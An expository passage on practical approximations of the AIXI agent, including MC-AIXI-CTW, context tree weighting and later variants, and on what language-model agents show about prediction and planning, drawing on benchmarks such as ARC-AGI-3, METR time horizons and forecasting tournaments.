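A person balancing a broom upright on one hand faces the same exponential growth as a weather forecaster, but much faster. The broom's angle from vertical doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so predicting it ten seconds ahead requires an initial measurement $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times more precise than the prediction. Yet people can keep a broom upright for minutes by watching it and moving their hand.

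Both methods need about the same amount of information. The ten-second forecast needs 50 additional bits of precision at the start, which is more than any instrument could deliver at once. Balancing needs at least one bit per doubling, which also adds up to 50 bits over ten seconds, but the person receives them while the broom is moving, at five per second, which ordinary eyesight easily provides.

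To steer, an agent has to predict only as far as its next correction. If a person balancing a broom can see a lean of one degree and takes 0.2 seconds to react, the lean grows to about two degrees before the hand moves. At that rate, a delay of two seconds would be long enough for the lean to double ten times, so the broom would fall before the hand moved. The speed of light makes some delays unavoidable. A signal takes between about 6 and 45 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back, so a rover approaching a ledge has to detect it and stop by itself.

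Steering works only if the agent can act on the system. A farmer can't divert a storm, but can choose a plan that works in any weather. A reply to the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay *superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a superintelligence asked for plans instead of predictions can come up with ones that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

A couple is planning an outdoor wedding three months away, on a date when it rains in 30% of years. Rain would cause a loss of 10 units if they have no tent, and a tent costs 1. The expected loss without a tent is 3, so renting one is worthwhile even though nobody can yet forecast that day's weather. If the couple can instead reserve the tent for 0.2 and pay the full price of 1 only if they use it, waiting for a reliable forecast two days before the wedding lowers the expected cost to $0.2+0.3\times1=0.5$.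 They need climate records, a two-day forecast and the option to decide late, but not a three-month forecast.

Leaving a decision open usually has drawbacks, and some decisions can't stay open. A surgeon who removes an organ cannot put it back to see whether the patient would have done better with it. The agent has to base such choices on what it can predict beforehand. A long delay between an action and its visible effects causes the same difficulty.

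### Experiments that must run in real time

A clinical trial of a drug's effect on five-year survival takes five years. Enrolling ten thousand patients instead of one thousand makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. Four such trials take 20 years if each depends on the result of the one before. If the researchers also need a year of thinking before each trial, the total is 24 years. A system that thinks a million times faster would save almost all of the four years of thinking, but the trials would still take 20 years.

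It could save more time by changing the experiments. It might test several possibilities at once, so that fewer trials have to wait for earlier results, or find a measurement at three months that predicts survival at five years. But someone has to check the early measurement against actual survival at least once, and those data take five years to collect unless earlier trials have already recorded them. A simulation can replace the trial only to the extent that it accurately predicts the drug's effects on the body, and for a new kind of drug, those effects are often what the trial is meant to find out. Software is much easier to plan for, because a program can often test a change in seconds and undo it if it fails.

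## Experiments with small universal agents

An agent can fail thousands of times in a simulated world, as in software, without doing harm. Between 2009 and 2011, Veness and colleagues used simulated mazes and games to test MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It replaces the AIXI equation's mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, and its expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search.

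### Context tree weighting

The candidate worlds in MC-AIXI-CTW are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the bits just before it. One tree might always give a 1 the same probability, while another might make that probability depend on whether the previous bit was a 0 or a 1.

Each tree learns its probabilities by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context so far, the probability of a 1 in that context is

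$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

A tree whose structure takes $\Gamma$ bits to write down starts with a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$. Small trees therefore start with more weight than large ones, much as short programs do in the universal prior.

Suppose the trees can use at most the previous bit. Two candidates are then possible, one that ignores the previous bit and one that uses it, and each starts with a weight of 1/2. The history begins with a 0 and continues 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0. The tree that ignores the previous bit gives these eight bits a probability of about 0.0011, and the tree that uses it gives them 0.075, 70 times as much. The tree that uses the previous bit now has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is a 1.

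Longer memories allow far too many trees to check one by one. Context tree weighting, which three information theorists published in 1995 as a method of data compression, adds them all up with a single formula:

$$P(n)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P(n0)\,P(n1)$$

Here $n$ is a context, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the two contexts that extend it one bit further back. $P_{\text{count}}(n)$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that have followed $n$. A tree can either stop at $n$ or split it into $n0$ and $n1$, and the formula averages the two options. At the maximum depth, only the counting term remains.

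A memory of five bits allows 458,330 possible trees, but each new bit changes the values of only six contexts. Veness and colleagues used a memory of 96 bits in several tests. The number of trees then has about $10^{28}$ digits, and the method still computes the exact mixture by updating 97 contexts per bit. A percept contains several bits, so the agent uses a separate mixture for each bit.

This speed is possible only because suffix trees are so limited. A lever that gives a reward on every hundredth pull has a short program, so it has considerable weight in AIXI's mixture. But a tree with 96 bits of memory can't represent it, because even at three bits per step, 96 bits cover only 32 steps. Veness and colleagues prove that in a world the trees can represent, the total squared error grows at most with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas Solomonoff's bound is constant.

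### Sampled futures and forced exploration

To choose an action, MC-AIXI-CTW simulates hundreds or thousands of possible futures and stores the results in a search tree. Each simulation has four stages.

1. Starting from the present history, follow the stored tree. Sample each percept from the predictor, and choose each action by its estimated value plus a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.
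2. On reaching a situation that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Take random actions from there to the horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the average value of every situation along the path.

If the search has visited a situation $T$ times and tried an action there $T_a$ times, the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/T_a}$. After 100 visits, the square root is about 2.1 for an action tried once and 0.2 for one tried 90 times. It grows with each visit in which the search doesn't try the action, so the search never abandons an action.

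The predictor also learns from the imagined percepts during a simulation, as in AIXI, and the program reverses these updates afterwards. With enough simulations, the result approaches that of a full expectimax search using the mixture of trees.

In practice, the agent searched only a few steps ahead, so exploration looked worthwhile only when its benefit came within those steps. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions during training. In tic-tac-toe, the probability of a random move started at 99.99% and was still about 61% after 500,000 moves.

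### Mazes, poker and a tiger

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine worlds without telling it the rules. In one of them, Tiger, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold, loses 100 for opening the other, and loses 1 each time it listens, which indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the door that seems safer loses 6.5 points on average. If it listens twice and hears the same answer both times, the door is safe with a probability of 97%, and opening it gains 6.7 points on average.

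In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair. It can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only while standing, so it has to listen, then stand up, then choose a door.

The table gives the resources that MC-AIXI-CTW needed for optimal or nearly optimal play. The last column gives the score of a simpler planner with the same learned model, horizon and number of simulations. This planner averages the results of random continuations after each possible first action, without building a search tree.

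| World | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward per step | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
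| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker uses only three cards. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056, which matches the agent's rounded score.

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper once. This earns exactly 0.25 per round, so the agent's score was optimal here too, and it had learned to risk a loss to make the opponent's next move predictable.

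Deep search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner lost reward on average. Veness and colleagues suggest that in most of their worlds, an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The experiments are therefore better evidence for context tree weighting than for long-range planning. The longest horizon was 12 steps, in the 4×4 grid.

The agent also matched or beat two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in all eight of these worlds where a comparison was possible. U-Tree needed up to two days for 50,000 steps, and Active-LZ was too slow for tic-tac-toe because it lists every possible percept at each step. Veness and colleagues wrote their own versions of both programs, and because U-Tree had no public reference version, its results depend partly on their design choices.

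The agent needs a lot of experience to learn such simple games. A suffix tree keeps separate counts for each context, so what the agent learns about one corner of the tic-tac-toe board doesn't carry over to the other three. A person who sees that the corners are equivalent needs far fewer games.

### Pac-Man with four steps of memory

The ninth world was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent moved through a 17×17 maze, looking for food and avoiding four ghosts. It saw only whether there were walls next to it and whether food or ghosts were in its direct line of sight, and it could smell food a few cells away.

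The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its score improved with both more experience and more simulations. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the experiment doesn't show how far the agent was from optimal play.

The settings explain some of the agent's limits. One step of this game takes 26 bits to record, so the agent's 96-bit memory covered less than four steps, and its search looked only four steps ahead. The agent could react sensibly to what was near it, but it could not remember the layout of the maze or plan a route through it. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

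They also tried replacing the random actions in the third stage of each simulation with the output of a second predictor, which learned which actions the search usually chose. This improved performance in the cheese maze and had similar effects in the other worlds they tried. Self-AIXI later made this kind of self-prediction central to its design.

### AIXI and its rivals in gridworlds

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared AIXI with several of its theoretical variants. They wrote their software in JavaScript, and an accompanying thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), describes it as both a research tool and an introduction to the field for newcomers.

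Most tests took place in a 10×10 maze. One tile contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with 75% probability at each step. Moving carried a penalty of 1, and hitting a wall carried a penalty of 10. The agent could see whether adjacent tiles were walls, but a dispenser looked like an empty tile until it gave a reward.

Even this maze required a much narrower set of hypotheses than AIXI's. A list of every 6×6 grid with two kinds of tile would have about 70 billion entries, so Aslanides and colleagues used two much smaller sets, like those in Aslanides and Everitt's maze examples. With the first set, the agent knew everything except the dispenser's location, while with the second it didn't know the layout either and kept a separate estimate for each tile.

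The less-informed agent earned more reward because it had more to learn, and so had more reason to keep exploring. The better-informed agent often stopped exploring too early.

AIXI also did better than Thompson sampling, although of the two only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. An agent using Thompson sampling picks one possible location, walks there and waits. If the location is more than six steps away, it is beyond the planner's horizon, so the agent has no useful plan for reaching it. The gap in performance shrank when Aslanides and colleagues extended the horizon to ten steps and gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action, since Thompson sampling simulates only one world at a time.

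Because of the short horizon, AIXI also did paradoxically worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one 75% of the time. With a reliable dispenser, one visit is enough to rule out a tile, so the agent soon eliminates all the nearby locations and sees no possible reward within six steps. With an unreliable one, tiles it has already visited could still contain the dispenser. Aslanides and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so the first six steps account for only about 6% of the total weight given to future rewards. The agents were therefore optimizing something quite different from the value in their definitions.

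Other agents sought information instead of reward. Two of them looked for percepts to which they assigned low probability. When only the dispenser's location was uncertain, they stayed at the dispenser because its random rewards remained unpredictable. Another agent, which tried to reduce its uncertainty about the maze, explored more, especially when the layout was unknown.

These comparisons show how the theories differ, but they can't show which theory is best in general. Aslanides and colleagues point out that the algorithms are models of rational behavior and are not meant to be efficient.

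### Planning against an epidemic

A suffix tree can branch only on recent bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets the tree branch on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the whole history, such as whether more than 10% of recent tests were positive. Context tree weighting works just as well with such questions, so the agent still gets an exact mixture over an enormous number of trees, but someone has to supply the questions.

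The researchers tested their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, on a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them, based on records of who emailed whom. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and has one of three levels of immunity, so the simulation has more than $10^{1{,}200}$ possible states. The agent sees only test results, which are sometimes missing.

At each step, the agent can do nothing, vaccinate one fifth of the population or quarantine a group of people, starting with those who link the most others. Each quarantined person reduces the reward by 1 per step, and each vaccinated person reduces it by 0.5. Positive tests also reduce the reward, and ending the epidemic adds 2 per person.

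The researchers generated 1,489 candidate questions. A selection procedure kept the ones whose answers best predicted rewards, mostly questions about the observed infection rate and how fast it was changing. Φ-AIXI-CTW then learned to end the epidemic early. It quarantined people at almost every step when vaccines were weak, but when they were stronger it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine only at certain moments.

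The agent also kept vaccinating people who already had maximum immunity. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the available questions didn't contain enough information for it to discover that a third dose was useless. When they selected questions with random forests, a standard method, the agent's results got worse with training.

The epidemic is the most complex environment in these experiments, and Φ-AIXI-CTW did much better in it than U-Tree and another program that learns decision trees. How much the agent planned is less clear. With weak vaccines, its behavior was close to the simple rule "always quarantine". The case with strong vaccines is better evidence of planning because the agent had to time its quarantines, but its policy there was clearly not optimal.

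### Adding models during the run

An agent with the wrong set of candidate world models may never recover, because more data cannot give weight to a model outside the set. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) addresses this problem with DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that accepts new models from a human while it runs.

A new model has no record of predictions, so the agent has to choose its starting weight. DynamicHedgeAIXI gives the model the weight it would have if it had made the same predictions as the agent's own mixture up to that point. From then on, the model gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts rewards. When memory is full, the new model replaces an old one.

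In the tests, a program played the part of the human. Every 4,000 steps, it replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one that had already trained on the latest 4,000 steps. At first, only 5% of the questions in a new model were useful, and this share rose by five percentage points with each replacement.

On the epidemic and on a small taxi game, DynamicHedgeAIXI's score stayed flat until useful models became available, then rose quickly. Its rivals could use the same questions but did far worse. The researchers had reduced the taxi's grid from 5×5 to 2×5 and removed the inner walls, partly to shorten the planning horizon. In rock-paper-scissors, where two questions are enough to describe the opponent, U-Tree was more stable, though DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally.

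The experiment shows that the agent can recognize a better model when given one, but not that it can invent one. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method transfers "a huge burden of learning" to the human expert, and they suggest automating the search for new questions.

### Networks trained on random programs

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to widen the set of hypotheses without having a person write them. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), they ran random programs on universal Turing machines, which can carry out any computation, and trained neural networks to predict the resulting sequences.

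Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that such data are valuable for training and can lead networks to learn universal prediction strategies. They call the choice of network and training data a key challenge.

Their programs were also limited in length and running time. According to Li and Teng, relaxing these limits while enlarging the network and its training set could bring the network closer to universal prediction, provided training still works well enough.

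Random sampling also limits training, because any particular complex environment rarely comes up. A billion training sequences can be expected to include a given environment only if its complexity is at most about 30 bits. For more complex environments, the network has to generalize from simpler or related programs.

The experiments also tested only prediction, so they say nothing about whether a planner could rely on such a network.

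### What remains after narrowing

The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every learning algorithm needs assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others, so no method is universal in the strictest sense. Even AIXI considers only computable worlds, but these smaller agents restrict their hypotheses much further, to suffix trees with 96 bits of memory.

MC-AIXI-CTW keeps several features of AIXI: it uses an exact Bayesian mixture, favors simple models and takes future learning into account in its search. Designers can also learn from its theorems that it needs some model in the mixture to be close to the truth in order to predict well. Veness and colleagues regard AIXI as a principle that can guide practical designs, and their agent is good evidence that it can.

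None of these features is unique to AIXI, since other researchers had already combined Bayesian learning with sampled search for more limited kinds of environment. AIXI is distinctive because it needs no advance knowledge of which computable world it is in, but the experiments removed this feature. Veness and colleagues chose the memory, horizon and amount of random exploration separately for each world. In the gridworlds where only the dispenser's location was uncertain, all hypotheses had equally long programs, so the preference for simplicity had no effect. A test of universality would have to keep all settings fixed and put the agent in worlds its designers had not anticipated.

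A designer can make an agent more general by combining mixtures. If two are combined with a weight of 1/2 each, the result loses at most one bit of total log loss compared with the better of the two, however long the agent runs. With 1,000 equally weighted mixtures, the loss is at most about ten bits. The agent therefore needs little additional experience, but someone has to build each mixture, and each one adds computing time. A network trained on varied data can cover many kinds of world without a separate model for each, though it gives up the exact mixture.

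## What language-model agents show

Language models are the broadest predictors anyone has trained on varied data, and agents built on them already complete large projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) reports that agents translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks. It also reports that agents found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Although nobody derived these agents from the AIXI equation, some researchers argue that they approximate both of its halves, with training on text in place of Solomonoff induction and written reasoning in place of expectimax.

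### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor that stores a sequence in about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss on it. If a model gives every word of a 1,000-word text a probability of 1/16, each word takes about 4 bits and the whole text takes about 4,000. Training a model to predict is therefore the same as training it to compress, and it can compress well only by detecting regularities.

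In their review of algorithmic compression, Genewein and colleagues cite experiments by Grégoire Delétang and others with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. Chinchilla compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size and speech recordings to 21.0%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 61.7%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, reached 30.3%.

These percentages leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data took up one gigabyte. Networks with up to 20 million parameters can beat the standard formats even when their size is included, but only on the kinds of data they trained on. The figures without the model are still the relevant ones for an agent starting a new task, because it already has its parameters, much as the robot in the unfamiliar house already has records from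 other houses.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to make the connection formal. They turn a trained model into programs that reproduce a given text $x$ and then continue it. Each program contains the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed, and the reference machine has the model built in. The universal prior's probability for $x$, written $M(x)$, adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with $x$. The programs made from the language model are only some of these, so their total weight $\overline{M}(x)$ satisfies

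$$\overline{M}(x)\le M(x)$$

Lower training loss shortens the compressed text, which raises $\overline{M}(x)$ toward $M(x)$.

This shows that training moves a model in the right direction, but not how close it gets. A model that cannot calculate the digits of π and gives each one a probability of 1/10 needs about 3.3 million bits to encode a million digits, although a program of a few thousand bits can print them. The inequality also holds for a predictor that treats every symbol as a coin flip. For next-word prediction, Wan and Mei replace $M$ with $\overline{M}$ without bounding the resulting error.

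The experiments test a practical suggestion, not the theory. Giving models a few worked examples before a text-classification task helped more when the models had been less confident on those examples. This result is useful, but one would expect it of many learners unrelated to Solomonoff induction.

Young and Witbrock (2025) explore a similar hypothesis about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Suwandi notes that such arguments do not show that any deployed model has a small approximation gap. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison in its title.

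### From a predictor to a planner

AIXI's recipe would turn the predictor into an agent by adding planning. Genewein and colleagues suggest doing this with software that uses extra computing time to search and plan before each action. They consider it an open question whether current agent software comes close to this, or whether models learn to plan internally when developers train them with rewards.

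A language model that reasons in writing writes out a few possible courses of action, often checks them, and picks one, whereas expectimax lists every possible percept. In the two-lever game, the model might write "try R once, then keep whichever lever gives more reward", which is the best policy for a horizon of more than four steps. It could have found this policy by comparing possible futures or by remembering similar puzzles, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

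Chess networks give clearer evidence of what happens inside a network. The network that learned to play from a chess engine's values was trained on 530 million positions from 10 million games. It solved puzzles whose positions had not appeared in training, but it did not match the engine, even with 270 million parameters. Researchers found that the intermediate layers of another chess network, Leela Chess Zero, represent future positions as well as the present one. Some of the planning had evidently moved into the network, as in Self-AIXI.

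The review also describes AdA, an agent that trained on a vast set of computer-generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. Given a new task and only a reward signal, it adapts within a handful of attempts, about as fast as a person. Its parameters don't change as it adapts, so everything it learns about the new task comes from its history, as with AIXI.

### No guarantee of universality

A proof that a network predicts as well as a Bayesian mixture applies only to the kinds of data the network was trained on. Genewein and colleagues tested networks that had learned to predict 256-symbol sequences from sources that context tree weighting can handle exactly. At that length, the networks' predictions matched those of context tree weighting almost perfectly. On 1,024-symbol sequences produced by the same rules, an older type of network got gradually worse and the transformers failed completely,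 while context tree weighting worked as well as before.

Practical language models have further limits. A model can consult only a fixed amount of text at once, called its context window, and human writing covers a tiny part of what computer programs can produce. Li and Teng's bounds for approximate predictors allow large errors in rare environments, even when average loss is low. A specialized system may well outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests, but according to *From AGI to ASI*, a fair comparison would give AIXI the language model's training data, and AIXI would then win once the tests became broad enough.

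### Models that also predict the actions

AIXI's candidate environments take the agent's actions as given and predict only the percepts. A language model trained on whole transcripts learns to predict the actions too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an ideal version of this, joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each action the agent takes adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted it, even if they predict percepts badly.

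Their example uses a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the percept is a copy of its choice. AIXI's usual mixture learns this easily because the environment's program is short. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the joint model never converges to the right prediction, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero.

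No program could generate such a sequence of actions. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, but in practice the agent's own policy would choose them, and it might never produce a harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI would behave badly in reasonable environments, only that it lacks a guarantee that the usual mixture has.

The trouble arises partly because some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Suppose the joint model gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0, and the remaining 0.4 to the sequence ending. Dividing both percepts' probabilities by their sum, 0.6, raises the correct percept's probability to 1. With this correction, the joint model eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and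 Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

A language model's probabilities always add up to one, so it resembles the corrected version. But the environments where people use language models are full of chance events, and the theorem does not establish how fast even the corrected version learns. Suwandi concludes that a good model of transcripts is not necessarily a good approximation of how the environment responds to actions.

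*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) points out that a model of the environment must cover every sequence of actions, while a model of one agent's transcripts needs to cover only what that agent does. In one example, an agent that may repeat an action indefinitely can reach infinitely many different beliefs about the hidden state, so the environment model must distinguish infinitely many cases. If the recorded agent never repeated the action more than twice, a model of its transcripts could ignore nearly all of those cases.

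### Actions as evidence

Even a perfect model of the transcripts can mislead an agent about its own actions. Suppose again that the players in the recordings pulled R only after an unrecorded tip that it would pay. An agent that treats its own pull of R as one more recorded event expects a reward of 1. But its choice is not evidence about the world, so the probability of G is still 1/5 and pulling R pays 0.2 on average. If this is the last pull, the agent should choose L, which pays 0.5.

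Pedro Ortega and colleagues call this error a causal delusion. Ortega later proposed a method that avoids it by updating the weights of hypotheses only on the world's responses, not on the agent's own actions. He proves that the agent's actions then differ greatly from the intended ones only finitely often. According to Genewein and colleagues, nobody has yet tested the method. Training the model on the results of its own actions should also help, because if it often pulls R without a tip, most of those pulls in its training data will have paid nothing.

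Some failures have a different cause. LMAct tested leading language models on six interactive tasks, including tic-tac-toe, chess and crosswords, and gave them up to a million tokens of expert play. The models could explain perfect tic-tac-toe play but did not play perfectly, and more demonstrations often made no difference or made them worse. In BALROG, a set of six games, even the best models made only modest progress, and they often scored lower when given pictures of the game. Genewein and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that such failures had persisted despite rapid improvements in the models. This judgment needs some revision given results from later that year.

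### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to AIXI's setting than any other widely used test. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of machine intelligence, released it in March 2026. The agent plays a small turn-based game without instructions. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as success, then plan a way through a series of levels.

The score depends on how efficiently the agent plays. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the agent took, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An agent scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. An agent that tries every possibility may therefore finish a game and still score close to zero.

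People can solve all the games. The foundation's April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at the March release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. An agent that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would get roughly that score, though the same average could come from perfect play in some games and failure in others.

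The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. The foundation uses the lower figure for comparisons with other models. The 37-point difference suggests that much of what looked like weak planning was a failure to keep the right information available. A player who forgets what a button did has to press it again, and each extra press lowers the score.

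These scores are strong evidence that a language-model agent can explore an unfamiliar environment and plan in it without anything like a search over all programs. But the games are a narrow sample of computable environments. Their designers made them for people to solve, nothing changes while the agent thinks, and the agent can make up for a mistake with extra actions. None of them tests whether an agent can avoid an irreversible trap in the physical world.

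### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how well they perform on longer work. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This differs from how long the agent runs and from AIXI's horizon, which counts future steps in a plan.

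*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so this figure is a rough lower limit. A short list of habits could not produce two days' worth of working software, so these agents meet the standard for useful planning in this field, at least on the tasks they complete.

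A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes, and METR's 80% time horizons are much shorter. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of every task, its 80% time horizon would be about 93 minutes. The larger gap suggests that failure depends heavily on the particular task and not just on its length. A model that can complete long tasks still fails some much shorter ones.

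Detecting and retrying failures makes an agent more likely to complete a plan with several parts. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of five independent parts has a 33% chance of completing all five. If it can detect a failed part and retry it once with the same odds, its chance of completing each part rises to 96%, and its chance of completing the plan rises to 82%. In software, automated tests can often detect these failures.

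### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test predictions of real events. The answers don't exist when forecasters submit their probabilities, so no model can have seen them in training. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a public contest with questions on politics, economics and other current events, as *Time* reported that September. In Metaculus's separate contests for AI systems, its professional forecasters were still clearly ahead of the best bots in the second quarter of 2025.

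The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reports an average of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, after adjusting for question difficulty.

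If an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term is randomness that no forecaster can remove. The second is the kind of error that Solomonoff's theorem bounds. The first term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so the difference of 0.02 measures how much further the model was from the true probabilities than the superforecasters were. If the superforecasters had been exactly right, the model would typically have been off by about 14 percentage points.

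All these results predate the models of 2026, so present systems may do considerably better. The results also provide little evidence about planning, because they test predictions of events that the forecast doesn't change, such as who wins an election. A planner has to know what would happen if it acted differently.

### Failures in long projects

Genewein and colleagues see today's models as weak at continual learning, tasks with very long contexts, and robust planning. A long project requires all three. The agent has to remember why it rejected an approach a day earlier, learn from results that could not have been in its training data, and notice when its plan no longer serves the goal.

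An agent can complete every step of a research project and still fail. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that working code and a finished report are weak evidence of a successful plan when no automatic test can check the conclusion.

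Human help can also hide failures. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. People who correct an agent partway through do some of the planning, much as the mentors do in Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs. The completed work is just as useful, but its success does not measure what the agent could have done alone.

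### General induction or familiar data

Genewein and colleagues offer two explanations for how well large models handle new tasks. The training data may be so broad that most "new" tasks closely resemble old ones, or the networks may have a built-in tendency to generalize correctly even where the data has no examples. They consider it an open question how much each contributes.

None of these measurements shows whether an agent can learn arbitrary environments or only those related to its training. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are new to the model, but a developer can train it on thousands of other games with buttons, keys and obstacles. Forecasting questions are about future events, but a model can train on the long histories of elections and interest rates. After enough related experience, an agent may need only a few more bits to describe a new task. It can then learn that task quickly even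 if it could not learn an arbitrary environment of the same total complexity.

A better test would control the model's training data. Researchers could train a network on environments generated by known rules, withhold one family of rules, and compare the network's actions in environments from that family with those of an exact Bayesian planner. This is possible for small networks, but for a language model trained on much of the internet, it is hard even to define which tasks are unfamiliar.

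A company that uses an agent to maintain ordinary software does not need to know whether the agent has learned to generalize beyond familiar tasks, as long as next year's tasks resemble this year's. This matters when someone sends a robot to repair a machine of an entirely new design, because the robot's record on familiar machines predicts its performance on the new one only if it has learned to generalize.

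## How the requirement compares with superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means a system far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks, though authors disagree about how much better it has to be, and in what way. A robot that can repair a machine of an entirely new design plans usefully, but nobody would call it superintelligent for that.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence described in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, must vastly outperform any current system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as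 people can do work that other animals cannot.

Faster hardware and more copies add little to exhaustive search. Bostrom expects computer components to be about ten million times faster than neurons, but with 2 actions and 4 percepts per step, that speedup would extend the planning horizon by fewer than eight steps. Dividing the search among ten million copies would extend it by no more than that, and copies help only with work that can be split up. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed needs a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one.

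Better judgment can reduce the search far more. If a locksmith can tell from signs of wear how 80 of a combination lock's 100 switches should be set, about a million combinations are left to try instead of $10^{30}$. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually create the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same tasks.

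### A bar above whole research fields

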